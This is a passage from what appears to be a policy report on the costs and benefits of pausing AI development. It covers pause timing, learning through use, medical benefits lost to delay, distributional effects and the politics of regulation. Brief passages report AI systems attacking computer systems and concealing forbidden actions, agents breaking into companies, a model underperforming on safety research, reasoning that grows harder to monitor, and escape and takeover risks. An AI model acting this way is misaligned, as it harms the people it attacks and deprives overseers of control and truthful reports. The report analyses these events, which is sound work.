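How much a year of delay lowers the risk depends on when it comes. Bostrom recommends pausing late, once a capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late, when AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better. If the laboratory spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for building stronger AI on safety research instead, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. Later pauses help less, and after about month 17 even a short one adds more danger than it removes. By then the laboratory is running a system so dangerous that each month of waiting carries a serious risk, and there is little development left for new safety knowledge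 to make safer.

Gan then assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. The best time to pause is still the start. A late pause becomes clearly better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless along the way. The best pause then starts after nine months and lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one. This difference is small, so on these numbers pausing at a slightly wrong time does much less harm than not pausing.

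Gan and Bostrom disagree mostly because their models assume that the danger arises at different stages. In Bostrom's model, the risk arises when developers launch the system, so they can study it beforehand without adding to that risk. In Gan's model, the laboratory takes a risk every month that it operates a capable system. A late pause looks attractive if developers can contain a powerful system while they study it, but if the system might escape from the laboratory, they need to do more of the research before they build it.

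### Waiting to find out

So far, delay has been useful because research makes AI safer. Even without that progress, delay may let people learn whether a step is dangerous before they take it, which matters most when they cannot undo it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful launch is worth 100, a disastrous one is worth −500, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting a year reduces the value of success to 95. If tests during that year are certain to reveal any danger, people will cancel a dangerous launch and lose nothing, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. This is more than twice the expected value of launching now, even though that was already positive.

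If the tests would catch the danger only half the time, waiting is worth 60.5. If they would never catch it, waiting is worth 35.5, which is less than launching now. The break-even point is a 9 percent chance of catching the danger, so even quite poor tests can justify a year's wait, but only if people would cancel the launch after a bad result.

People have less reason to wait when they can reverse a mistake. If they could withdraw a bad system after losing only 20, launching now would be worth 88, more than waiting for perfect tests. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within hours, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped human control.

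### Learning with time or through use

Economists who have studied this problem disagree about where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time. In their model, a new technology raises economic growth and can spread to every sector, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

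In their numerical example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster is 20 percent. If a disaster does occur, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a future one, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where the technology could do least damage and add others as confidence grows. Under this policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

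Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and if growth will be very fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. The second reason applies to an economy that goes on indefinitely but not to a person of 85, and their model leaves out people who die while they wait.

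Their figures are also a poor guide to extinction risk. The worst damage in the example is five times what a sector produces, and the economy continues afterwards. The model deals with how widely people use a technology, but a dangerous AI system could escape from a laboratory before anyone outside had used it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that information about AI's harms doesn't simply arrive with time. A laboratory may not be able to find out how a chatbot affects students' motivation or how a new algorithm changes social media, because these effects depend on how millions of people respond. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses AI.

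The next table shows the best level of adoption in the first period under this model. The example is without discounting and assumes that a harmful AI does four times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If people cannot learn from use | If they can learn and can reverse adoption | If they can learn but cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All uses | All uses | All uses |
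| 20% | All uses | All uses | Two-thirds of uses |
| 27% | None | All uses | 45% of uses |
| 35% | None | All uses | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

When people can reverse adoption, learning is a reason to go faster. They can try the technology even at a 35 percent chance of harm, because they will give it up if it goes badly. When they cannot reverse it, learning makes optimists more careful and moderate pessimists bolder. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent holds back a third of the uses in case of bad news. Someone who puts it at 27 percent, and would otherwise have stayed out, tries some uses to learn more.

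The argument works well for the harms Gans has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and weak cybersecurity, but it is much weaker for extinction. Adopting AI for only half of its possible uses limits the damage from misinformation, but it would not limit the damage from a system that escapes and kills everyone, and no one would be left to apply the lesson in a second period.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. People learn by expanding a technology, which is risky because they cannot shrink it again, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Regulation is difficult because the company knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and stands to gain more from success, or lose less from failure, than society does.

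Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period and raises the cap or leaves it alone as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of rule gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the company learns privately and however strongly it favours risk. The cap holds back a company that wants to rush. If a company goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution benefits everyone because society has even more to lose than the company does.

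Among the rules with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway, provided the set of possible technology levels is fixed. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, which people will want to extend or end early as soon as they learn something new.

The result supports pacing over both unrestricted expansion and a halt with no fixed end, but it does not determine how strict the limit should be. To set the limit, the regulator must first decide how fast the technology should expand if there were no company to account for, and that requires an estimate of what a year of waiting would achieve. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that waiting can also give people time to reduce the danger. Their approach can include this effect, but they don't try to measure its size.

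### What use can teach

Barnett's argument that technologies become safe through use is a broader version of Gans's. Barnett doubts that abstract thought or narrow laboratory experiments usually make a technology much safer. As an example of safety gained through use, Barnett cites language models, which have become better at doing what people want and at keeping to their safety rules over several years of heavy use. Barnett sees no evidence that this good behaviour is deceptive, only a logical possibility that it is.

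The usual reply is that people cannot learn from a failure that kills them. The AI Futures Project argues that assessing a system's risks after the event doesn't work when "a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". Assessors have to anticipate failures, which is much harder than investigating a crash.

How much people can learn from a year without accidents depends on how a dangerous system would fail. Suppose they think a system is equally likely to be safe or to have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in its first year. If nothing goes wrong that year, they should lower their estimate that the system is dangerous from 50 percent to about 49, because they would probably have seen the same thing in either case. If a dangerous system would instead have had a 90 percent chance of causing a visible but minor accident, they should lower the estimate to about 9 percent.

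People can learn a lot about a fatal failure from using a technology only if smaller failures of the same kind come first. This happened with aeroplanes, where a crash killed the people aboard but left investigators to find the cause. Supporters of a halt expect that with AI, no such smaller failures would come before a fatal one.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. They count against Barnett's claim, made in January, that deception is only a logical possibility. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Concealment is therefore no longer hypothetical, though this does not show that ordinary good behaviour is an act. But everyone survived, and researchers are now investigating the causes, which is the kind of learning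 Barnett describes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge past caution by what happened afterwards. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They think that call now looks premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. This version of their paper came out in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. Even without that incident, three years without a disaster would be weak evidence about much more capable systems, though it would be good evidence about the systems of those years.

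### Whether safety research is paying off

Recent evidence on safety research is mixed, and none of it gives a yearly rate of progress. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which leading laboratories have worked on for several years. Anthropic's team originally aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have advanced further. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

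*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, so two leading teams have now turned away from the most ambitious version of this research. It therefore looks less likely that a year or two would be enough to understand these systems fully. The change is more encouraging for short pauses, because the work that replaced the ambitious research should produce results in about that time.

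Lindsey also gives an example of safety knowledge losing its value. Developers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but newer models do more of this reasoning internally. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method that worked well on one generation of models may therefore give people less protection from the next. In Gan's model, an early pause is less valuable when safety knowledge loses its value in this way.

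The other open question is whether AI can speed up safety research as much as the rest of AI development. Gan cites Dario Amodei's argument that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, and finds this encouraging but too vague for a regulator to depend on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes at least one concrete success, an automated system for finding ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The company reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the system met the goal of matching the people who search for such weaknesses for rewards.

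That success concerns misuse, where researchers can easily check whether an attack on the safeguards has worked. Alignment research is harder to check. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on safety research than on comparable research into making AI more capable. If this problem is common, a pause that relies on AI to do the safety research will achieve less than AI's performance on other tasks suggests.

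### What to measure

Companies have begun to publish some relevant figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

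The figures on research and computing power show how fast development is moving and how much effort goes into safety, but not how much that effort reduces the danger. The figure on oversight comes closer to measuring that reduction, because a company could record what share of its agents' harmful actions it catches and how that share changes as it spends more on monitoring.

To measure the effect of time directly, a laboratory could train several models with hidden bad aims that it had chosen itself. It could then give some teams of researchers a month to find and remove those aims, and others three months or a year. If the teams with a year did much better than the teams with a month, that would be evidence for a long pause, while hardly any improvement would be evidence against one. Running the experiment both with and without AI assistance would show how much AI speeds up the work.

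Another experiment would test how well safety knowledge lasts. Researchers could apply methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and record how much of the benefit remains. Gan names this as one of the two things most worth measuring, along with how much safety research reduces the danger. The result would also help settle whether a pause should come early or late.

All of these experiments rely on failures that people survive. If a system capable of taking over would behave differently from any that researchers can test, the results will make safety research look more productive than it is. Researchers could allow for this by counting only part of the measured benefit, but they would have to guess how much.

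Regulators need only a lower bound on safety productivity, though. In Gan's scenario, evidence that it is at least 69% of the fitted value would make both promises possible. Evidence that it is at least the full fitted value would cut the loss of services by more than two-thirds.

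## How large the delayed benefits are and who would lose them

A regulator deciding on a delay needs to know what benefits each year of it would lose as well as how much safety it would gain. So far this report has mostly counted the loss as a whole year's deaths, which is why a year of delay had to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.85 percentage points to break even for people now alive. That figure is right only under three assumptions, each of them doubtful: that advanced AI would end most deaths soon after it arrived, that nothing else would have prevented those deaths, and that the delay would hold back the research needed to prevent them.

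### How quickly death rates would fall

Bostrom's models assume that death rates fall on the day of a successful launch. But he does not expect systems just short of superintelligence to cut worldwide death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach enough people. A superintelligence would presumably find treatments faster, but someone would still have to test, make and deliver them.

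Trials alone take years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which follows drugs that AI helped to discover or design, sets out the stages with figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

| Stage | People tested | Time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
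| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Together the phases of clinical trials take roughly two to seven years, and only 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that start them get through. AI could improve the pass rate a great deal by choosing better candidates. It can do less to shorten the trials, because a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to run long enough to show whether people age more slowly.

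As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI discovery is disputed, because the company that discovered it used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Of the earlier AI candidates, one got no further than Phase 1 and another failed in Phase 2.

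Laboratory results are arriving faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9 percent) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target. In another experiment, the models rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies (very small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions worked.

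These results are impressive for models that were not built for biology. But attaching to a target is an early step, and a drug must also reach the right tissue, do something useful there and not harm the patient. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less by 2030 than the digital parts. It also predicts strong incentives to overcome the physical bottlenecks.

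None of this puts a limit on what a superintelligence could eventually do. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to add only ten years to life expectancy. If success adds ten years instead of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years, the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never model falls from 97 percent to 20 percent.

### A ten-year delay, recomputed

Slow trials by themselves make little difference to the best launch date. If the medicine always arrives five years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year still delays the medicine by a year. If research lowers the risk by 20 percent a year and Bostrom's other assumptions hold, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 10.8 percent, and a five-year wait for the medicine barely changes that figure.

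The size of the benefit matters far more. If a successful launch cut death rates by only a fifth, then under the same formula people should launch once the risk fell to about 2 percent. Someone who puts the starting risk at 10 percent should therefore wait seven and a half years instead of launching at once.

Barnett's ten-year delay would mean 680 million deaths if AI ended all ordinary deaths on arrival. The same change here is to assume that AI would prevent only a fifth of deaths, starting five years after it arrives.

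1. Without the delay, the benefits start in year 5. With it, they start in year 15.
2. About 68 million people die in each of the ten years between, or 680 million in total.
3. AI would have saved a fifth of them, which is 136 million people.
4. That is 1.7 percent of the eight billion people now alive, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1.7 percentage points, or 0.17 points a year.

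Half of the 136 million die after the delay has ended, in years 10 to 15, so counting only deaths during the delay would give 68 million.

The loss shrinks further if people use the delay to prepare. They could build factories, train staff and agree on faster trials, so that the medicine arrived two years after the launch instead of five. The loss also shrinks if other medical research would have saved some of the same people.

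| What advanced AI would do | Deaths from a ten-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| End all ordinary deaths on arrival | 680 million | 8.5 points |
| Prevent a fifth of deaths, starting five years after arrival | 136 million | 1.7 points |
| Prevent a fifth of deaths, with the five years shortened to two if there is a delay | 95 million | 1.2 points |
| Prevent a fifth of deaths after five years, when other medicine would have saved half of those people anyway | 68 million | 0.85 points |

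On every row but the last, Barnett would still be right to reject a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point. But the margin is much smaller than before, and a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 would be clearly worthwhile on every row except the first. The fifth is an invented figure, and a reader who expects AI to abolish ageing within a few years of its arrival would need a number close to the first row.

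### Specialised tools or general agents

The last row of the table assumes that medicine would make progress without stronger general-purpose AI. Guy Raveh, replying to Barnett online, argues that it can. Raveh thinks most of AI's scientific advances so far have come from biological tools such as AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The dangers people worry about come mainly from large language models, so governments could slow those models and speed up the biological tools.

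Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medicine depends on a whole economy of discovery, manufacturing and delivery. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed other industries, including large-scale helium liquefaction. Barnett concludes that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse ageing. On this view, slowing general agents to avoid their dangers would also delay the cures.

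Barnett's MRI example suggests that specialised tools are a poor substitute for general AI, but it also counts against the idea that AI would end most deaths soon after it arrived. If a cure for ageing needs industries that do not exist yet, general agents would have to build those industries first. They might do it much faster than people could, but factories and power stations take time to build even with excellent planning.

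General models are catching up with specialised ones at protein design. GPT-6.2's designs had a 10.9 percent success rate, against 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, though the tests were different. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and chose which ones to send to the laboratory. But 凤凰网 also reports a computer-based test in which 43.7 percent of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. If that lead holds up in the laboratory, a pause on general models would hold back protein design too, and Raveh's proposal would mean giving up more than it would have a year or two ago.

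The boundary between the two kinds of AI is also hard to draw. GPT-4b micro is a small OpenAI model for protein engineering. According to oskarpearson's *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*, the proteins this model redesigned raised markers of stem-cell reprogramming more than 50-fold in laboratory cells, compared with the natural versions. That work bears directly on ageing and needed only a small model, but OpenAI made the model from a general one, as it did with its later biology model, GPT-Rosalind. GPT-Rosalind beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a test of reading scientific literature and planning experiments, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. A regulator could preserve at least this kind of progress by letting companies adapt existing general models to biology while stopping them from building stronger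 ones.

Another proposal is to spend the money directly on research into ageing. Its supporters estimate that the AI industry spends around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research receives far less than $10 billion. Sceptics reply that people are not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. That is probably true of a sudden twentyfold increase in funding, but the objection is weaker if a small field's funding only doubles or triples.

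Bostrom argues that a treatment that slows ageing would justify a longer pause even before any patient receives it, because people who expect the treatment already expect to live longer. He models an extreme case in which death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a capable AI system exists. This lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically with a 3 percent discount rate; with a 1.5 percent rate, the pause becomes much longer if the risk is high. Bostrom thinks such treatments are more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he never estimates their probability. This is a significant gap because his main results assume that death rates don't change until the launch.

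### What a pause leaves in place

People could keep using existing models during a pause, and those models would probably become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

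The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. During a pause nobody would reach new levels, so the slower rate is the better guide. Even at that rate, a task that cost $100 would cost about $4.50 after two more years.

A lower price per answer does not always mean a lower price per completed task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the quality-adjusted prices of AI services fell by roughly half each year, much more slowly than the cost of answering an exam question. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer models generate far more reasoning before they finish. A hospital that wants an AI agent to run its appointments cares more about the price per task than the price per answer.

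How far prices would keep falling during a pause also depends on its rules. The model that answered the science questions so cheaply was newer than the one that first reached the score. If a pause let companies train cheaper models up to the present level of ability, prices could keep falling. MIRI's draft agreement would ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, so most further savings would have to come from cheaper chips.

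Existing abilities would also spread during a pause. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Biologists could therefore use many more AI assistants during a pause than they do now, although no assistant would be better than the best one available when the pause began. In Gan's model, customers lose services because a laboratory moves the computing power behind them to safety research, which not every pause would involve.

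Nobody has measured how much of AI's potential medical benefit today's models could deliver. A short pause probably loses little, because hospitals and drug companies have barely begun to use these models. The loss from each further year should grow as they run out of new uses for them. Dangerous abilities would also become cheaper and more widespread during a pause, because it gives no protection against misuse of the models people already have.

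### Who loses most by waiting

An average hides how much people's interests in the launch date differ. Bostrom points out that old people are more likely to die before a late launch, whereas young and healthy people can wait longer without much danger. The table applies the simple rule for when to launch to three people in a rich country. It uses round figures for their yearly chance of dying and assumes that research lowers the risk from AI by 20 percent a year.

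| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 15 years |
| Aged 60 | 1% | 4.8% | 3.7 years |
| In their early eighties | 5% | 20% | None |

The rule assumes each person's death rate stays constant, so the waits it gives are slightly too long. Even so, the grandparent would launch today at a risk 20 times higher than the level the grandchild would wait for. No single date is best for both, so choosing one by calculating for the average person means deciding whose interests should give way.

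Serious illness, like old age, favours an earlier launch. Poverty does too in Bostrom's account, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The average person in a poor country also has fewer years left to live. Poor countries have younger populations, which alone would favour a later launch, but Bostrom finds that this does not fully make up for their lower life expectancy at birth, which can be more than 25 years below that of the richest countries.

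This argument assumes that the benefits reach poor people at about the same time as everyone else, which the history of medicine gives little reason to expect. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them were still waiting a decade later. If treatments developed with AI spread in the same way, people in poor countries would bear the full risk of extinction from launch, and many of them would die before the treatments arrived. They may still have an interest in speed, but they also have a strong one in how governments share the results.

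### Whether the worse off should come first

Many theories of social policy hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than his main models do, because it gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who gain most from speed.

The effect of age depends on what makes someone badly off. If people are worse off when they have few years left, the old count as worse off and the case for speed grows. If people are worse off when they have lived only a short time so far, the young count as worse off and the case weakens. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill both of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger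 claim merely for having lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans, which are the same for these two.

The most serious challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but living far beyond 70 does not make a person much better off. If a launch carried a 10 percent risk, a 20-year-old would lose, on average, five of the 50 years that count, and the centuries that success might add would count for little. An 80-year-old would already have had a full life and would have no special claim to a quick launch. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if this view were right.

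He replies that people undervalue long lives because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful launch might remove. Even so, old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would not shorten a year of life by more than a month, even to spend the remaining time in excellent health.

Bostrom's evidence about elderly patients is a convincing answer to the claim that extra years are worth little to the person who lives them. It gives no reason to reject a related view about fairness, which Bostrom mentions but treats separately. Someone can agree that an 80-year-old would enjoy another century and still think it unfair to risk a child's first 70 years to provide it. People who hold that view should favour a longer wait than the average-based models recommend.

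### What past precautions cost

Economists have measured some of the effects of past restrictions on technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people used less heating as a result and that more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. Germany also closed reactors and replaced much of their output with coal power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that this caused about 1,100 deaths a year, mostly from air pollution.

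Slow drug approval harms patients too. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for more FDA reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that the benefits of earlier access were equivalent to as many as 310,000 years of life, while the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The first figure is an economic gain expressed in years of life, not a count of patients saved, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the old pace was too slow.

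Haste and ignored warnings have done more harm in other cases. A trial in 2000 linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, and its maker kept selling it until 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005), in *The Lancet*, estimated that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and American drivers went on using it for decades. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points because of lead.

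Barnett cannot find a historical case that clearly vindicated extra caution about events with enormous consequences, but there is at least one for a smaller danger. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few were American. False alarms may also be rarer than critics of precaution suggest. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and judged only four to be genuine.

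These cases are a poor guide to how often warnings about AI will prove right, since researchers chose them for what they illustrate. The nuclear closures are still useful because they show that the death toll depended on what replaced the reactors. People died because they went without heating or breathed coal smoke. During an AI pause, patients would have existing models, specialised tools and ordinary medical research. Regulators can reduce the deaths from a delay by paying for more of all three.

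## Whether moderate measures are easier to get than a pause

Even a pause that did patients very little harm would save nobody if governments never adopted it. Campaigners choosing between measures can multiply the chance that governments adopt each one by the amount it would then lower the risk. A modest measure that governments are likely to adopt can therefore be worth more than a strong one with poor prospects.

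### Chance of adoption times effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A package of outside testing and extra safety spending would lower that risk by one percentage point, and governments have a 60 percent chance of adopting it, so the expected reduction in risk is 0.6 points. A worldwide pause of one year would lower the risk by six points but has only a 5 percent chance of adoption, so its expected reduction is 0.3 points.

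The benefits lost by delay hardly change the comparison. A year's delay harms people now alive at most as much as 0.85 percentage points of extinction risk, and only if governments adopt the pause. Subtracting this harm, weighted by the chance of adoption, lowers the value of the pause from 0.3 to 0.26 points.

The result is much more sensitive to the other inputs, as the table shows.

| Situation | Moderate package | One-year pause |
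|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60% × 1 = **0.6** | 5% × 6 = 0.3 |
| A serious accident makes both more popular | 70% × 1 = 0.7 | 20% × 6 = **1.2** |
| The package turns out to be weak | 60% × 0.3 = 0.18 | 5% × 6 = **0.3** |
| A campaign raises the chance of the package by 2 points, or of the pause by 1 point | 2% × 1 = 0.02 | 1% × 6 = **0.06** |

The last row matters most to a campaigner. One more supporter adds little to a testing law that is likely to pass anyway, so someone could do more good by campaigning for the pause even if they expect the package to do more good overall.

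One measure can also change the chance of getting another. If a testing law trains inspectors and so raises the chance of a later pause from 5 to 8 percent, that adds about 0.18 points to the law's value. If the law instead lets politicians claim they have dealt with the problem, and the chance of a pause falls to 2 percent, its value falls by the same amount.

### Shulman's case against an early pause

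Carl Shulman, who wrote the cost-benefit case for catastrophe prevention with Thornley, applies similar reasoning to the timing of a pause. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained why he had not supported the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, though he agreed with a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

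Shulman's main reason is that extra time will be more useful later. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI, and takeover to become a real threat at about the same point. Having six months instead of two to align a system could then make a huge difference. Clear evidence of such abilities would also increase political support for restrictions.

He fears that an early voluntary pause would use up the chance of a later one. The companies most worried about extinction would be the most likely to join, and the least worried would gain on them. Countries that stayed out would also gain ground, especially because the pause proposed in the 2023 letter covered training large models but not building chip factories and data centres. The race could then be closer when it became most dangerous, and the leader would have less time for safety.

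Shulman's first choice is an international deal to control the pace of development once AI is automating AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. He thinks a close race between companies might be the worst outcome.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that for any given level of public concern, campaigners should look for policies that add a lot of safety and annoy their opponents as little as possible. He said a six-month moratorium would infuriate people who want AI's benefits soon, and its effect on safety is unclear. Shulman agreed and said he would rather ask politicians for alignment research and for the power to stop companies cutting corners. He was enthusiastic about an American executive order that required developers to report on the training of powerful models, because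 it hardly slowed progress and left a later pause possible. He said he might see a binding agreement among all the great powers differently.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A rule that is easy to introduce may also be easy to abolish, so its supporters need to consider how long it would last as well as its chances of being adopted.

Shulman's argument also gives less reason to wait now than it did in 2024, because the period he wanted to save a pause for may be close. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of software engineering. Gan's finding that an early pause usually works best doesn't contradict Shulman, because Gan's model begins only once AI has fully automated software engineering.

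### Whether waiting makes a pause easier

Campaigners for a pause reply that nobody can time a political demand so precisely. They argue that support grows as people become familiar with the idea, so anyone who wants a pause in a few years has to start asking now. There is some evidence that asking early doesn't rule out later support. The 2023 letter failed to bring about a pause, yet three years later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow development. But Shulman worries mostly about pausing early rather than asking for a pause early, and nobody has tested what happens to public support after a pause in which nothing goes wrong.

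Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that delay makes a pause less likely for several reasons:

- AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be extremely profitable, so companies will lobby harder to keep going.
- AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research into stronger AI, and probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person with a good model can do the work of a team, secret research also becomes harder to catch.
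- A company that has kept its lead in order to spend it on safety at the last minute may not do so. Pausing would certainly damage its profits, while the harm from continuing would still be uncertain.
- Human-level AI may change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer work.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A government that paused development would therefore risk shrinking many people's savings, and the risk grows as people invest more in AI.

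Dickens concedes that job losses could make a pause easier to get. Many people already dislike AI, and if it starts to replace them at work, they may demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the economic incentives against one.

Shulman argues that a late pause would remove more risk than an early one, and Dickens argues that governments would be less likely to adopt it. Both can be right, because the expected benefit of a pause is its chance of adoption multiplied by the risk it would remove. If an early pause has a 25 percent chance of adoption and would remove two percentage points of risk, it reduces expected risk by 0.5 points. If a late one has a 10 percent chance and would remove six points, it reduces expected risk by 0.6. They do disagree about politics, since Shulman expects strong evidence of danger to make restrictions more popular and Dickens expects the money at stake to matter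 more.

Another objection is that the moderate measures may be too weak. Even the AI Futures Project's fairly demanding cap on risk would leave about a 40 percent chance of AI takeover in its example. If the danger is that large, passing the moderate measures probably wouldn't be enough to protect people. The objection is much weaker for someone who puts the initial risk at 5 percent, because they have less need for a drastic measure.

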